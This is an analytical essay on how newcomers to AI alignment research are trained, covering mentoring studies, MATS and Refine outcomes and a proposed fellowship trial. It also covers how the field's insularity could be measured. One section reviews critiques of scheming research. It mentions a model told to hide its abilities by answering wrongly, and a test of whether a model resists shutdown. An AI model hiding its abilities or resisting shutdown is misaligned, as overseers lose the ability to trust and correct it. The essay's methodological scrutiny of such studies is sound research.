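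Trainees were more likely to succeed when their two mentors' work differed and their own work resembled both. Liénard and colleagues interpret this as a benefit of synthesis. However, the mentors' records of training people contributed far more to the accuracy of the study's model than the difference between the mentors did. A trainee's odds of success were 8.9% higher for each additional person the postdoctoral mentor trained per decade.

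Differences between mentors may also carry a risk. Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, followed more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related parts of physics and chemistry. Those with several doctoral supervisors did better than those with one. But when the supervisors' expertise was more diverse, the scientists they trained were more likely to go on to train either many students of their own or none. Wang and colleagues found a similar spread among papers that made new combinations.

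These trainees spent years in each mentor's field, far longer than the engineer's month of reading. Doctoral programmes that teach students to work across disciplines are a closer test of broad preparation. *Productivity, impact, and collaboration differences between transdisciplinary and traditionally trained doctoral students* (2017) reports that these students published as much as traditionally trained students, had greater impact, and collaborated more across disciplines. The group was small, and the students had entered a special, federally funded programme, so they may have differed from the others at the start.

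### Boot camps and everyday help

If much of a mentor's knowledge is tacit, we would expect trainees to need more than a few days to learn it. In *Null effects of boot camps and short-format training for PhD students*, Feldon, Jeong and colleagues (2017) looked for lasting benefits from courses of two days to eight weeks at the start of a doctorate. They followed 294 life-science students at 53 American institutions, including 48 students who had taken such a course. Each student submitted a research proposal or report before starting and after each of the first two years. Two experts scored each one without knowing who had written it. The researchers also recorded publications and asked students how well they had settled into the research community.

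None of the 115 comparisons showed a significant benefit from taking a course. When the analysis adjusted only for gender, two differences were significant at the usual 5% level, and both favoured students who had not taken a course. Chance alone would produce about six such results in 115 independent comparisons, and neither remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

The study could easily have missed a modest benefit. With 48 students in one group and 246 in the other, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations. Word (2017), in *When Do Workshops Work?*, points out that the courses also had different aims. Only 22 students reported training in experimental design, for example, and the study would probably have missed a benefit of half a standard deviation among them.

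Word, who writes for an organisation that runs short computing courses, adds that doctoral students soon learn much of the same material anyway. A short course may do more for someone who can't take a longer one, such as the engineer, who has no department to teach her what she missed. Word's own evidence is weaker, though. In a survey of 530 people who had taken the organisation's workshops, 77% said they felt more confident with the tools, but confidence is a poor measure of skill. Word and Feldon agree that people generally learn more when teachers spread the same hours over a longer period.

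Feldon and colleagues suggest that the courses may have taught skills in the wrong order. In their earlier research, students improved little at experimental design and data analysis until they could use the literature to frame a study and state a testable hypothesis. This is some of the most direct support for reading early, but it concerns the literature on the student's own question, not distant fields. The order in which skills appear also doesn't prove that teaching the earlier ones would make the later ones develop sooner, because students might find it easier to write a good introduction than to design a good experiment.

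Two years later, in *Postdocs’ Lab Engagement Predicts Trajectories of Ph.D. Students’ Skill Development*, Feldon, Litson and colleagues scored four years of writing samples from 297 students on 12 research skills to find out who helps students improve. When postdocs took an active part in laboratory discussions, students had 4.2 times the odds of improving steadily (95% interval 1.6 to 11.1). If 20% of students improved steadily in laboratories where postdocs stayed quiet, this would mean 51% did in laboratories where postdocs took an active part.

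The presence of postdocs made no clear difference unless they joined in. Help from senior students and senior students' engagement with the literature also predicted improvement, although the intervals were again wide. Supervisors' activities did not significantly predict improvement. Because every student had a supervisor, these results can't show whether having one helps. Students who have a supervisor may gain more from nearby colleagues who recently solved the same problems.

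The study was observational, and a laboratory where postdocs speak up may also be better run in other ways. It also tested many possible predictors, so some of these estimates are probably too high. But the result fits with other research. *How Mentoring Networks Shape Early-Career Grant Success* (Setiono, Ho and Lambert, 2026) found that holders of US career-development grants relied on several mentors for different things. Research mentors helped with papers and grants, while other people more often gave career advice and personal support.

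### Asking for original agendas

The AI company Conjecture ran Refine in 2022 to produce researchers with their own, radically different plans for solving alignment. Its founder scored the programme at zero out of five by that target in *Conjecture's What I Learned Running Refine*, a few weeks after the first five participants finished. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from existing approaches. A third was still developing an idea, a fourth had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth wanted to learn more before working on alignment.

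He blamed three things. He had advertised mainly on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, two communities closely tied to alignment, so the applicants were alike in many ways and he could not expect to find a linguist or a sociologist among them. He had chosen people who each lacked at least one trait he thought independent researchers needed, such as tolerance for working alone. And the programme had spent too little time at the start on how alignment might fail and what others had already tried. He recommended beginning with a "sweeping tour of the state of the art".

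That last recommendation supports reading broadly within alignment, and it comes from someone who had wanted unorthodox thinkers. A newcomer who doesn't know the existing plans can't tell whether hers is different. But he had no comparison group that took the tour, so he was guessing that it would have helped.

Five people are also too few to show that the approach fails. Even if each participant had a one-in-five chance of producing an original agenda, which would be remarkably good, a group of five would produce none about a third of the time. A few weeks is a short time to wait for one, too. The participants published around 25 posts on a research forum, and all said they would highly recommend the programme. AFFINE's participants were similarly enthusiastic, but we don't know what either group would have done without these programmes.

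PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems) is a fellowship that brings researchers from other disciplines to alignment. It tries to recruit the kind of outsider who performed well in studies of how science is done. Refine's founder thought PIBBSS had assembled a more varied group than Refine had, but had also struggled to attract people from the fields furthest from alignment, such as the social sciences. He was comparing the programmes' recruitment, not the quality of their fellows' research.

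### Apprenticeship at MATS

MATS, where Nanda has mentored many beginners, is more conventional. It places fellows with established researchers for about 12 weeks, usually to work in the mentor's area. In summer 2026, about 2,200 people applied and MATS made about 120 offers.

| | Refine, 2022 | MATS |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Five unorthodox thinkers, mostly from communities near alignment | About 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each recent intake |
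| Reading | Little systematic reading at the start | A taught course in 2023, since replaced for most fellows |
| Projects | Participants' own ideas | Usually within a mentor's area |
| Mentoring | Feedback from the founder, with no assigned mentors | An assigned mentor and support from staff |
| Reported results | No radically different agendas, about 25 forum posts | 68% of alumni who answered a 2024 survey had published alignment research |

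MATS has changed how much it teaches before research begins. In summer 2023, its scholars took a remote course, Alignment 201, with a discussion group and further reading from their mentors. The following winter, MATS replaced this with discussions of AI safety strategy for most scholars. Nanda's scholars instead followed a month-long curriculum that ended in a short research project, which helped decide who went on to the main programme.

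Because nearly everyone's training changed at once, we can't tell whether the reading was useful. If MATS had kept the course for a randomly chosen half of the scholars that winter, it could have compared their research with that of the other half.

### What the alumni figures leave out

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes. Of the 72 who replied, 78% were working on alignment, either in a job or independently. The most common publication was a post on the forum LessWrong. While 72% called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, 82% said this of their peers. The mentors who helped least generally had little time or little mentoring experience.

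Only 46% of alumni replied, and about 85 did not. The true share who worked on alignment is presumably somewhere between 36%, if none of those 85 did, and 90%, if all of them did. People who have left a field have less reason to answer its surveys, so the non-respondents may have been less likely to work on alignment.

Longer support seems to lead to more finished work. MATS found that 75% of 36 scholars in a four-month extension in 2024 published something, counting forum posts and code as well as papers, and 57% of those (about 15 people, or 43% of the group) had work accepted at a conference. But these scholars had applied to continue existing projects, which were presumably more promising than the projects of those who stopped.

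A more recent survey, in 2025, drew 123 replies. MATS reports that 83% of the 12 respondents from one older group had published since the programme, compared with 33% of the 18 from the newest. The newest group had had much less time to publish, so we can't infer much from this difference about whether the programme was getting worse. When asked how MATS had helped, 32 people named research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The CV and the reference may partly help alumni get jobs that equally good applicants would otherwise have got, which might not benefit alignment research.

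Competitive admission makes the effect of MATS itself harder to measure. Its acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, according to a comment headed *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. People admitted through such a selective process would often have gone into alignment without help.

*An evaluation of the Mellon Mays Undergraduate Fellowship's effect on PhD production* (Prenovitz, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) used comparison groups to study an American programme that encourages students from under-represented minorities to take doctorates. It found no significant effect on the rate at which such students earned them. A fellowship can have many successful alumni without measurably changing that rate.

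### Can MATS predict who will do well?

In May 2026, someone with access to MATS's internal records produced 31 analyses of how it selects fellows. The website names no author, but the data come from MATS (2026) and include applications, mentors' ratings and later publications. The analyses describe many of their own limits, but they also contain mistakes. For example, one table lists nearly everyone from recent intakes at both a safety organisation and a leading AI company, which is hard to believe.

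In MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, applicants who passed selection had usually scored higher on a coding test than those who did not. A randomly chosen successful applicant had the higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 70% to 78% of the time, depending on the intake. But among the selected fellows, scores had almost no relationship with mentors' later ratings, with correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02 in three intakes.

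The analysis recommends giving the test less weight, but the evidence for that is weaker than it looks. MATS has ratings only for people it admitted, and anyone admitted despite a poor coding score probably had another strength. Berkson's paradox could therefore be hiding a real benefit, as in the research on elite performers. A commenter on *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* makes a similar point about tests for graduate admission. MATS would have to randomly admit some people with low scores to find out whether the test is useful.

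Other information from applications predicted mentors' ratings little better. *MATS's What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* states that this information explains less than 25% of the variation in ratings, but its table gives 8%, 34% and 26% for the three intakes. Even these figures are too high, because a model with several predictors and fewer than 70 people will fit some of the noise. For the first intake, the model seems to have used about five predictors for 57 people. Five random predictors would explain about 9% of the variation on average, slightly more than the 8% that the real ones explained.

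*MATS's Cross-cohort validation & discovery* reports that reviewers' scores for an applicant's publication record helped predict later publications. This is useful to an admissions committee, but newcomers can't learn from it how to write their first paper.

Fellows also write a research plan during the programme, which reviewers score. *MATS's Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* found almost no correlation between those scores and later publications (−0.04 to 0.08). People who write convincing plans may be no better at carrying them out, or the plans may change too much for their first versions to matter. Either would be a reason not to spend weeks perfecting a plan before trying it, although the scores may also be unreliable.

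Weak evidence suggests that outsiders to AI do well. In one intake, mentors gave an average rating of 7.9 out of 10 to the nine fellows who had a referee from an academic science outside AI, compared with 7.4 for the rest (*MATS's Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*). Nine people are too few to rely on, and outsiders may have needed to be unusually good to get in. In 2026, the formula for ranking applicants to experimental projects multiplied the research score by 0.6 if the applicant's experience was in a distant area, which would cut the total by a fifth for someone with equal marks on everything.

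Mentors' ratings may not be sensitive enough to detect differences in training. Mentors rate four qualities, including technical skill and knowledge of AI safety, but may not be distinguishing between them. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that a single overall impression accounts for 60–70% of the variation. The average rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 over four intakes while admission became more competitive, which doesn't match the claim in the comment on rising standards that ratings had consistently increased. Mentors may compare each fellow with others they have recently met, in which case the average would hardly move even if everyone improved.

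### Choosing between two offers

Suppose two researchers offer to mentor the engineer. One is famous, has ten other trainees and would meet her once a month. The other is less well known but would meet her every week, and has two experienced researchers in the group who read one another's drafts.

She should probably choose the second mentor. Feldon and colleagues found that active postdocs and senior students predicted improvement better than the supervisor did, and MATS alumni got less from mentors who were short of time. Ma and colleagues found that students whose mentors had more trainees were less likely to win prizes. Liénard and colleagues found that trainees of prolific mentors were more likely to stay in academia, which seems to favour the famous researcher. But a prolific mentor may help mainly through money and contacts, and staying in academia is much easier than winning a prize.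 She could ask each mentor's former trainees what they are doing now and how often they got comments on their work.

Once she has joined, reading and discussing papers with the group for an hour each week would suit her better than an intensive fortnight, if the evidence on spacing applies. She could start a project alongside these sessions. The case for adding an outside mentor, such as an economist who studies incentives, is weaker because the studies of diverse mentors followed people who had trained with each mentor for years. Still, meeting for an hour a month would take little of her time, and the economist could quickly tell her if an idea was out of date.

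### A trial within a fellowship

A fellowship could test reading and outside mentoring without sending anyone away to work alone. It could leave each fellow with the mentor who chose her and randomise only who gets the added reading and outside mentoring. This would avoid assigning students to mentors at random, which Ma and colleagues say is impossible because it may harm careers. A fellowship also already admits people in batches, pays them and can find them a year later.

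The first lottery would decide how fellows spend two paid weeks before the main programme. Half would read widely in alignment and one distant field, and the other half would do small projects. The second lottery would give half of the fellows a weekly hour with a researcher from another discipline. The rest would spend that hour with an additional alignment researcher, so that extra attention alone could not explain any difference. Finding those researchers should be possible. For the winter 2024–25 MATS programme, 87 would-be mentors wanted a total of 223 scholars, while MATS expected to accept 80.

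With 120 fellows, 30 would be assigned to each combination of reading or building, with or without an outside mentor. Organisers could still use all 120 fellows in each comparison, first between the 60 who read and the 60 who built, then between the 60 who had outside mentors and the 60 who didn't. Most mentors have only one or two fellows, so organisers couldn't compare fellows under the same mentor, but they could balance the groups by type of research and previous publications.

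A year after the programme, every fellow would submit her best piece of work, and an assistant would remove the names. Some reviewers would come from alignment and some from other fields. Because mentors' ratings mostly reflect one overall impression, each reviewer would score only one quality, such as usefulness or originality. Fellows who had left research would stay in the comparison and receive the lowest score. Reviewers would also guess each fellow's group, because a long list of economics references might reveal who had done the reading. Accurate guesses would show that the blinding had failed.

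A study of one intake would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation, which means that a randomly chosen fellow from the better group would outscore one from the other group about 64 times in 100. Two weeks of reading is unlikely to make that much difference. Three intakes would lower the detectable difference to 0.3 standard deviations, at which the fellow from the better group would score higher about 58 times in 100. Reviewing 360 pieces of work, with four reviewers each spending an hour on every piece, would take 1,440 hours.

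Fellows would also share ideas, so someone who had spent two weeks reading economics would help friends who hadn't. This would make reading look less useful than it is, so organisers should ask fellows where their main ideas came from. They should also check citations after five years or more, since both the most novel papers and the future prizewinners' students started slowly.

The results would apply most directly to people in competitive fellowships who have a mentor to correct them. A newcomer working alone might gain more from reading, because nobody else would tell her what had already failed. But she might also gain less, since she would have no help choosing what to read.

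## How insular is alignment research, and how could insularity be measured?

*Insularity* is the degree to which a field's members cite, work with and recruit one another more than chance would predict. If alignment research is insular, a newcomer who asks a mentor in the field what to read will get a list with the same gaps as the mentor's own reading. Researchers in an insular field may repeat work that another field has already done, or miss errors that an outsider would notice. They may also work faster, because people who share terms and assumptions have less to explain.

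When an interviewer asked 17 AI safety experts what mistakes the AI safety community had made, eight said it was too insular. The subject didn't come up in every interview, so more might have agreed if asked.

### Old ideas under new names

The most specific complaints concern interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) explains how two groups came to study the same models separately. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, were publishing detailed analyses of language models by 2016. Chris Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for research on image models, where the approach was new. His group turned to language models in 2021, and many people worried about AI risks took up the subject too. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their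 work on forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops, where few NLP researchers saw it.

When alignment researchers began submitting papers to academic conferences, NLP researchers recognised some of the ideas. Yonatan Belinkov complained that one paper failed to engage with about five years of work, including direct precedents and better baselines. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Another example is activation patching, in which researchers copy part of a model's internal activity from one run into another to see whether the output changes. A popular guide by Nanda credited the technique to a 2022 paper, but two other teams had used it on neural networks in 2020.

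People who rediscover a method may also repeat the mistakes others made with it. Someone who reinvents probing, for example, may not know that a probe's success proves little without a baseline. NLP researchers learned this early on, when many probes seemed to find more information in random representations than in those of a trained model. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many of the same criticisms apply to newer tools such as sparse autoencoders.

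Stephen Casper (2023), in *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*, makes a similar criticism from within AI safety. A single neuron in a model often responds to several unrelated things. AI safety researchers use the terms "polysemanticity" and "superposition" for this, but machine-learning researchers had studied a closely related problem since at least 2012 under the name "entanglement". Casper acknowledges that Olah's team knew of that research and that a later paper discussed it much more thoroughly. But he thinks the different terms have helped keep apart two groups working on the same problem.

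Different terms also make keyword searches unreliable. If the engineer searched for "superposition", she would miss most papers on entanglement. She could instead describe the problem in plain words to an AI model or an NLP researcher and ask what other fields call it.

Casper has often heard people in AI safety tell junior researchers to start projects and not to read much, which he calls "a recipe for developing insularity and blind spots". He has no data on whether people who build first rediscover existing work more often than others do. Reading first wouldn't necessarily prevent rediscovery either, because popular introductions to mechanistic interpretability often begin their account of language models in 2021 or 2022. A newcomer could spend three months on their recommended reading and miss the earlier NLP work. She needs reading or advice from outside the community, which she could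 get while building.

Some of the charges go too far. Casper argues that explaining how a model works resembles program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, but one reader replied that calling this reinvention was far too strong. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit mechanistic interpretability researchers with going beyond earlier work in at least one discovery, that of induction heads, which are components that work together to help a language model continue a repeated pattern. Much of the evidence for rediscovery consists of social media posts by NLP researchers, who presumably complained about the cases that annoyed them most. An accidental repeat can also serve as a replication if somebody notices that the results match.

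The two groups have since moved closer. NLP researchers now speak at mechanistic interpretability meetings and use the label for their own work, partly because it attracts students and money. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the subject, concludes that the dispute encouraged both groups to re-evaluate and combine their methods.

### Scheming AIs and talking apes

A close community might also be too ready to believe its own results. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) raise this concern about research on "scheming" (AI systems covertly pursuing goals that conflict with people's). They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

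A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". Researchers took such moments as evidence of language without working out how often they would happen by chance. Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, later recorded and counted the signs of his own chimpanzee, Nim. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and funding for ape language research collapsed.

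Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in studies of scheming. Many claims rely on anecdotes, and experiments often lack hypotheses and control conditions. Researchers have no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and they often overstate their results. In one study, researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and it did. The researchers presented this result as a warning that models might hide their abilities, but it could simply show that models follow instructions.

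According to Summerfield and colleagues, a small, overlapping set of authors wrote most of these papers, and all of them belong to a "tight-knit community" that has argued that extremely capable AI may arrive soon. As far as they could tell, none of the main studies they reviewed had yet gone through formal peer review.

The comparison with ape language research is a clearer argument for better experiments than for openness. Terrace belonged to the field whose claims he overturned. He had hoped to confirm them, and he found the error because he kept complete records. Summerfield and colleagues don't measure how closely researchers who study scheming work together, or whether those researchers make more errors than researchers in other fields. Summerfield and colleagues don't deny that AI systems could scheme, and they praise the field for sharing code and data.

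Outsiders can suggest controls that insiders haven't considered. Suppose an engineer tests whether a model resists shutdown by telling it both to finish a task at all costs and to shut itself down. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing whether the model wavers in the same way over a harmless conflict, such as an instruction to recommend one dessert and information that another is better. If it does, she may have measured how the model handles contradictory instructions in general, not how it responds to shutdown in particular.

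### What closeness saves

Working with familiar people is quicker. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (2025), the independent researcher Alex Altair says it is much easier to take on someone he knows than to vet a stranger. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, says even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compares to three years in other fields. If a developer will replace a model within months, a forum post about its flaws may be useful when a journal article would come too late.

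Academics also did much to create the separation. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says most of them dismissed alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently. Saphra compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Alignment researchers may have had little choice but to set up their own forums, training programmes and sources of funding.

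This explanation fits the past better than the present. Safety is now a popular subject in computer science departments, and researchers who avoid academic venues do so partly by choice. Krueger wrote in 2023 that AI safety researchers outside universities tended to give him three reasons: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were too busy.

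Transformer also describes how friends, colleagues and funders in AI safety live and work in a few places, chiefly London and the San Francisco Bay Area. One funder, Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder, has put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI since January 2024. When ten researchers in such a network agree, they may all have heard the same argument from the same person, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

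### Counting who works with whom

None of this shows how insular alignment is compared with other fields. One measure is *homophily*, the share of ties, such as co-authorships, that join members of the same group. This share means little unless it is compared with the share expected by chance. In a network of 90 alignment researchers and 10 economists who choose their co-authors at random, about 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of ties will join two people from the same field, even though nobody prefers their own.

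The *E-I index* compares external ties (E), which join people from different groups, with internal ties (I):

E-I index = (E − I) / (E + I)

The index runs from −1, when every tie is internal, to +1, when every tie is external. In the example, chance alone would give 0.18 − 0.82 = −0.64, so this index also needs a baseline.

*Assortativity* has the baseline built in:

assortativity = (observed homophily − expected homophily) / (1 − expected homophily)

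A value of 0 means that people mix at random, and 1 means that every tie is internal. If 91% of the ties in the example were internal, assortativity would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Strictly, the expected share (0.82 here) should account for some people having more co-authors than others.

### Counting who cites whom

Citations can show contact between people who have never worked together. The simplest measures are the share of a field's citations that go to other fields and the share of citations to the field that come from other fields. These shares can differ. If alignment papers cited economists but economists never cited alignment papers, alignment researchers would be learning from economics without influencing it.

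Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023), in *We are Who We Cite*, studied both directions for NLP, the field whose members had complained about newcomers ignoring their work. In about 77,000 NLP papers, 81.8% of citations went to computer science and only 7.6% to linguistics. To describe the spread in one number, they propose a *citation field diversity index* (CFDI):

CFDI = 1 − (sum of each field's squared share of the citations)

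The Gini-Simpson index is the chance that two citations picked at random go to different fields. If 80% of a field's citations go to computer science, 10% to economics and 10% to philosophy, its index is 1 − (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.34.

Between 1980 and 2020, NLP's score for outgoing citations fell by 0.18, or about 30%, while the average for all 23 fields in the study rose by 0.08. The paper's abstract reports that NLP's engagement with other fields fell more steeply, from 0.58 to 0.31, but the 0.31 matches the score for NLP's incoming citations. It is therefore evidence about who uses NLP research, and is of little use for judging how widely NLP researchers read.

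The share of NLP papers' citations that go to other NLP papers rose from 5% in 1980 to 40% in 2020. Wahle and colleagues interpret this as growing insularity, but the share only reached the average for all fields in 2022. A small field has few papers of its own to cite, so this share tends to rise as the field grows, even if nobody's habits change. We should expect the same in alignment. To separate the effect of growth from insularity, researchers would have to compare alignment with another field that has grown at a similar rate.

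The diversity index would also work badly for alignment because it treats all of computer science as one field. The score would be about the same whether alignment researchers cited only one another or cited many NLP papers. It would miss the gap between the two interpretability communities unless someone divided computer science into much smaller subjects. Even then, reference lists show only roughly what people have read.

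### Counting rediscoveries

Insularity can lead researchers to rediscover existing work. The share of papers whose main method or finding had already appeared in work they don't cite would measure this directly, but nobody seems to have measured it for alignment.

Organisers could draw 200 alignment papers at random and mix them with 200 from a comparison field. Two experts from neighbouring fields would read each paper and look for an earlier equivalent, with an AI model suggesting candidates. Almost any paper vaguely resembles some earlier one, so they would record a rediscovery only if both agreed that the earlier work used essentially the same method or reached the same finding. Organisers would then ask each paper's authors whether they had known about the earlier work, because leaving out work they knew about makes the paper worse but doesn't show that they were ignorant of the other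 field.

If the true rates were 20% in alignment and 10% in the other field, samples of this size would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At two hours per reading, the experts would need 1,600 hours.

The result would also help newcomers decide how much to search before they build. Suppose a typical project takes the engineer 15 working days, all of them wasted if an equivalent already exists, and a half-day search would find that equivalent half the time. The search is then worth her time if more than about 7% of such projects are duplicates, because 0.5 / (0.5 × 15) = 6.7%. Duplication does her little harm in a practice project, since she is building to learn.

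### Do safety and ethics researchers work together?

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined co-authorship between AI safety researchers and AI ethics researchers, who study harms such as biased software and intrusive surveillance. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. A language model then removed papers that weren't mainly about either subject, which left 6,442.

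Each paper's score was the proportion of its matching keywords that came from the safety list. A paper with a score of 1 was pure safety, one with a score of 0 was pure ethics, and anything in between was mixed. Authors were scored the same way across all their papers. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 1,233 were pure safety, 1,003 were pure ethics, and 2,328 were mixed.

Roytburg and Miller report homophily of 83.1% among authors. Safety researchers make up 55.1% of the pure authors and ethics researchers 44.9%, so random mixing would produce homophily of 0.551² + 0.449² = 50.5%. The E-I index is 0.169 − 0.831 = −0.66, compared with about −0.01 for random mixing. Taken at face value, these figures show that the two groups are largely separate.

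The overall share of ties that are within a group, 83.1%, is higher than the share for either group. Safety researchers have 73.5% of their ties with one another, and ethics researchers 68.2%. The overall share is higher because a tie between the groups is included in both groups' figures but only once in the overall figure. Suppose there are 100 such ties. The group figures then imply about 277 ties within safety and 214 within ethics, and the overall figure is (277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1%.

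The arithmetic works only if no ties lead to a third group, but mixed authors make up just over half of the network. If Roytburg and Miller had left them out, homophily among the remaining pure authors would be 100%. By the paper's definitions, a pure safety author can never have written a paper with a pure ethics author, because that paper would need a score of both 1 and 0. Roytburg and Miller more probably assigned each mixed author to the nearer group or used looser labels than the paper describes. The 50.5% baseline would then be only approximate, although any fairly even split gives a similar number. They have since released their code and data, so someone could check how they treated mixed authors.

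A more serious problem is that the same papers determine both the labels and the ties. Suppose researchers have no preference about whom they work with and flip a coin to decide whether each paper is about safety or ethics. Each has written three papers and takes the label of the majority. Two who have written one paper together will have the same label 62.5% of the time instead of 50%, because the shared paper pushes both labels the same way. Shuffling the labels at random, as Roytburg and Miller did to test their result, doesn't account for this. A fairer test would label people by their earlier papers and then look at whom they work with later.

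The study's abstract also states that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the two communities. But the underlying table shows that 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers pass through the 5% of *authors* with the most co-authors. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the share was still 86.4%. A few well-connected people therefore link researchers across the whole network, and their importance has little to do with the divide between safety and ethics.

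The figures on distance are similarly mixed. Chains of up to five steps connected 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, fewer than the 21.5% expected if the labels were assigned at random. But the chains connected only 15.0% of pairs within ethics, so ethics researchers were slightly easier to link to safety researchers than to one another.

The two groups probably work together less than chance would predict, but by a smaller margin than one might infer from the 83.1% figure. The study also covers only one field that neighbours alignment, so a safety researcher who wrote half her papers with economists would look just as insular as one who wrote none with them.

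### A network that looks more open

A group of social science doctoral students published another co-authorship network in 2026, and it gives a different impression. They hand-picked 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025, aiming to include what practitioners regard as the field's canon. The papers have 1,815 authors at 363 institutions, and more than 95% of the authors belong to a single connected network.

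The assortativity by type of institution, such as university, company or non-profit, was only 0.087. If random mixing would put 40% of ties between institutions of the same type, an assortativity of 0.087 would mean that about 45% of ties were actually of this kind. Converting Roytburg and Miller's homophily to the same scale gives (0.831 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.66.

The two results are compatible because a field can have little contact with other subjects even when its institutions collaborate. In the smaller network, fewer than 10% of authors had more than one affiliation, but they made up over 60% of the quarter of authors who most often linked others. Many had moved between universities and industry in mid-career. When a researcher leaves a university for Anthropic and keeps writing papers with her old colleagues, she connects two institutions without bringing anyone new into alignment.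 Low assortativity across institutions may therefore indicate a close-knit field.

The network contains only safety papers, so it doesn't show whether alignment researchers also work with people in other fields. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers in the network but had a much lower ranking for connections than elite universities. That may partly reflect how people list their affiliations. A fellow who works with a company researcher may still list her university, which makes universities look more central.

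### What the choice of papers changes

The sample of 200 papers is small. One reader pointed out that MATS alone has contributed to about 185 papers, and estimated that adding papers from the lists kept by MATS and similar fellowships would bring the total to 400 or 500. Including these papers might strengthen the measured links between institutions, because fellowships draw mentors from many of them.

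Roytburg and Miller left out preprints and forum posts. Researchers who publish at conferences have already chosen to engage with academics, so a study of conference papers misses the people most likely to be insular. Counting forum posts would probably make alignment look more closed, but it could also reveal conversations with outsiders that never led to a joint paper.

Some ways of choosing papers bias a measure of insularity. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, grouped papers into clusters by their citations, then looked for clusters about three areas of AI safety. This is a sensible way to follow a subject's growth, but the papers in a cluster are grouped by their citation links to one another, so they would look insular whatever their authors' habits.

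Any measure of insularity also depends on whether "alignment" means a subject or a community. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* treats AI safety as a community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. By that definition, an NLP researcher who studies the insides of language models may be an outsider. If alignment is a subject, her work is part of it, and alignment researchers who cite her are citing their own field. A measure of alignment's contact with other fields would then not show the split between the interpretability communities.

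### A yearly measure

To track insularity over time, organisers would have to choose a corpus and counting rules once and keep to them. The corpus could include conference papers, preprints, the published output of research organisations and fellowships, and forum posts that report a result or develop an argument at length. Different versions of the same work would count as one, and links in a post would count as references. Organisers should also publish results for conference papers alone, so readers can see how much the posts affect the results.

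A researcher would count as a member of the alignment community if at least half of her work over the previous three years was in the corpus. Organisers would then examine all her papers from the current year, including those on other subjects written with people from other fields. This keeps the papers used to determine her membership separate from those used to measure her ties to other researchers.

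Fairness in machine learning would be a reasonable comparison field, since it is also young, growing and close to computer science. Organisers could match each alignment paper with a fairness paper from the same year with a similar number of authors. For the chance baseline, they would shuffle membership only among researchers who have similar numbers of papers and work in the same country, because people tend to work with those nearby.

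| Measure | What to calculate each year | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Co-authorship | Assortativity between alignment researchers and everyone else | Shuffled membership, and fairness researchers |
| Citations going out | Share of references to work outside alignment, and its diversity across narrow subjects | Matched fairness papers |
| Citations coming in | Share of citations to alignment papers that come from outside | Matched fairness papers |
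| Recruitment | Share of people new to the corpus who had published in another field | People new to fairness research |
| Rediscovery | Share of sampled papers with an earlier equivalent they don't cite | Fairness papers that the same experts read |

The recruitment figure would show whether Refine's narrow pool of applicants was typical. The rows should stay separate because a combined score could hide a field citing outsiders more every year while hiring fewer of them. Comparing alignment with fairness research would also be more informative than looking at either field alone. If co-authorship assortativity were 0.6 in alignment and 0.5 in fairness research, most of alignment's apparent insularity would be normal for a young field.

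Insularity matters only if it makes research worse, so any measure of it should be compared with research quality. Independent teams could try to reproduce the main results of 100 alignment papers each year. Organisers would then check whether papers with fewer outside co-authors and references failed to reproduce more often than others on the same topic. Citations would be a poor measure of quality. Wahle and colleagues found that highly cited NLP papers usually drew on a wider range of fields than other papers before 2000, but on a narrower range in the 2010s.

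Even that comparison could mislead, because careful teams may both consult outsiders and check their results more thoroughly. A funder could get better evidence by choosing half of its approved projects at random and giving each an hour with a researcher from a neighbouring field before work begins. Experts who didn't know which projects had received the hour would later count the rediscoveries. If the hour cut the rediscovery rate from 20% to 10%, a trial with 200 projects in each group would probably detect the difference. The consultations would take outside researchers 200 hours, or five working weeks, and prevent about 20 duplicate projects. If each of those projects would have taken three weeks, that would save 60 weeks of work.
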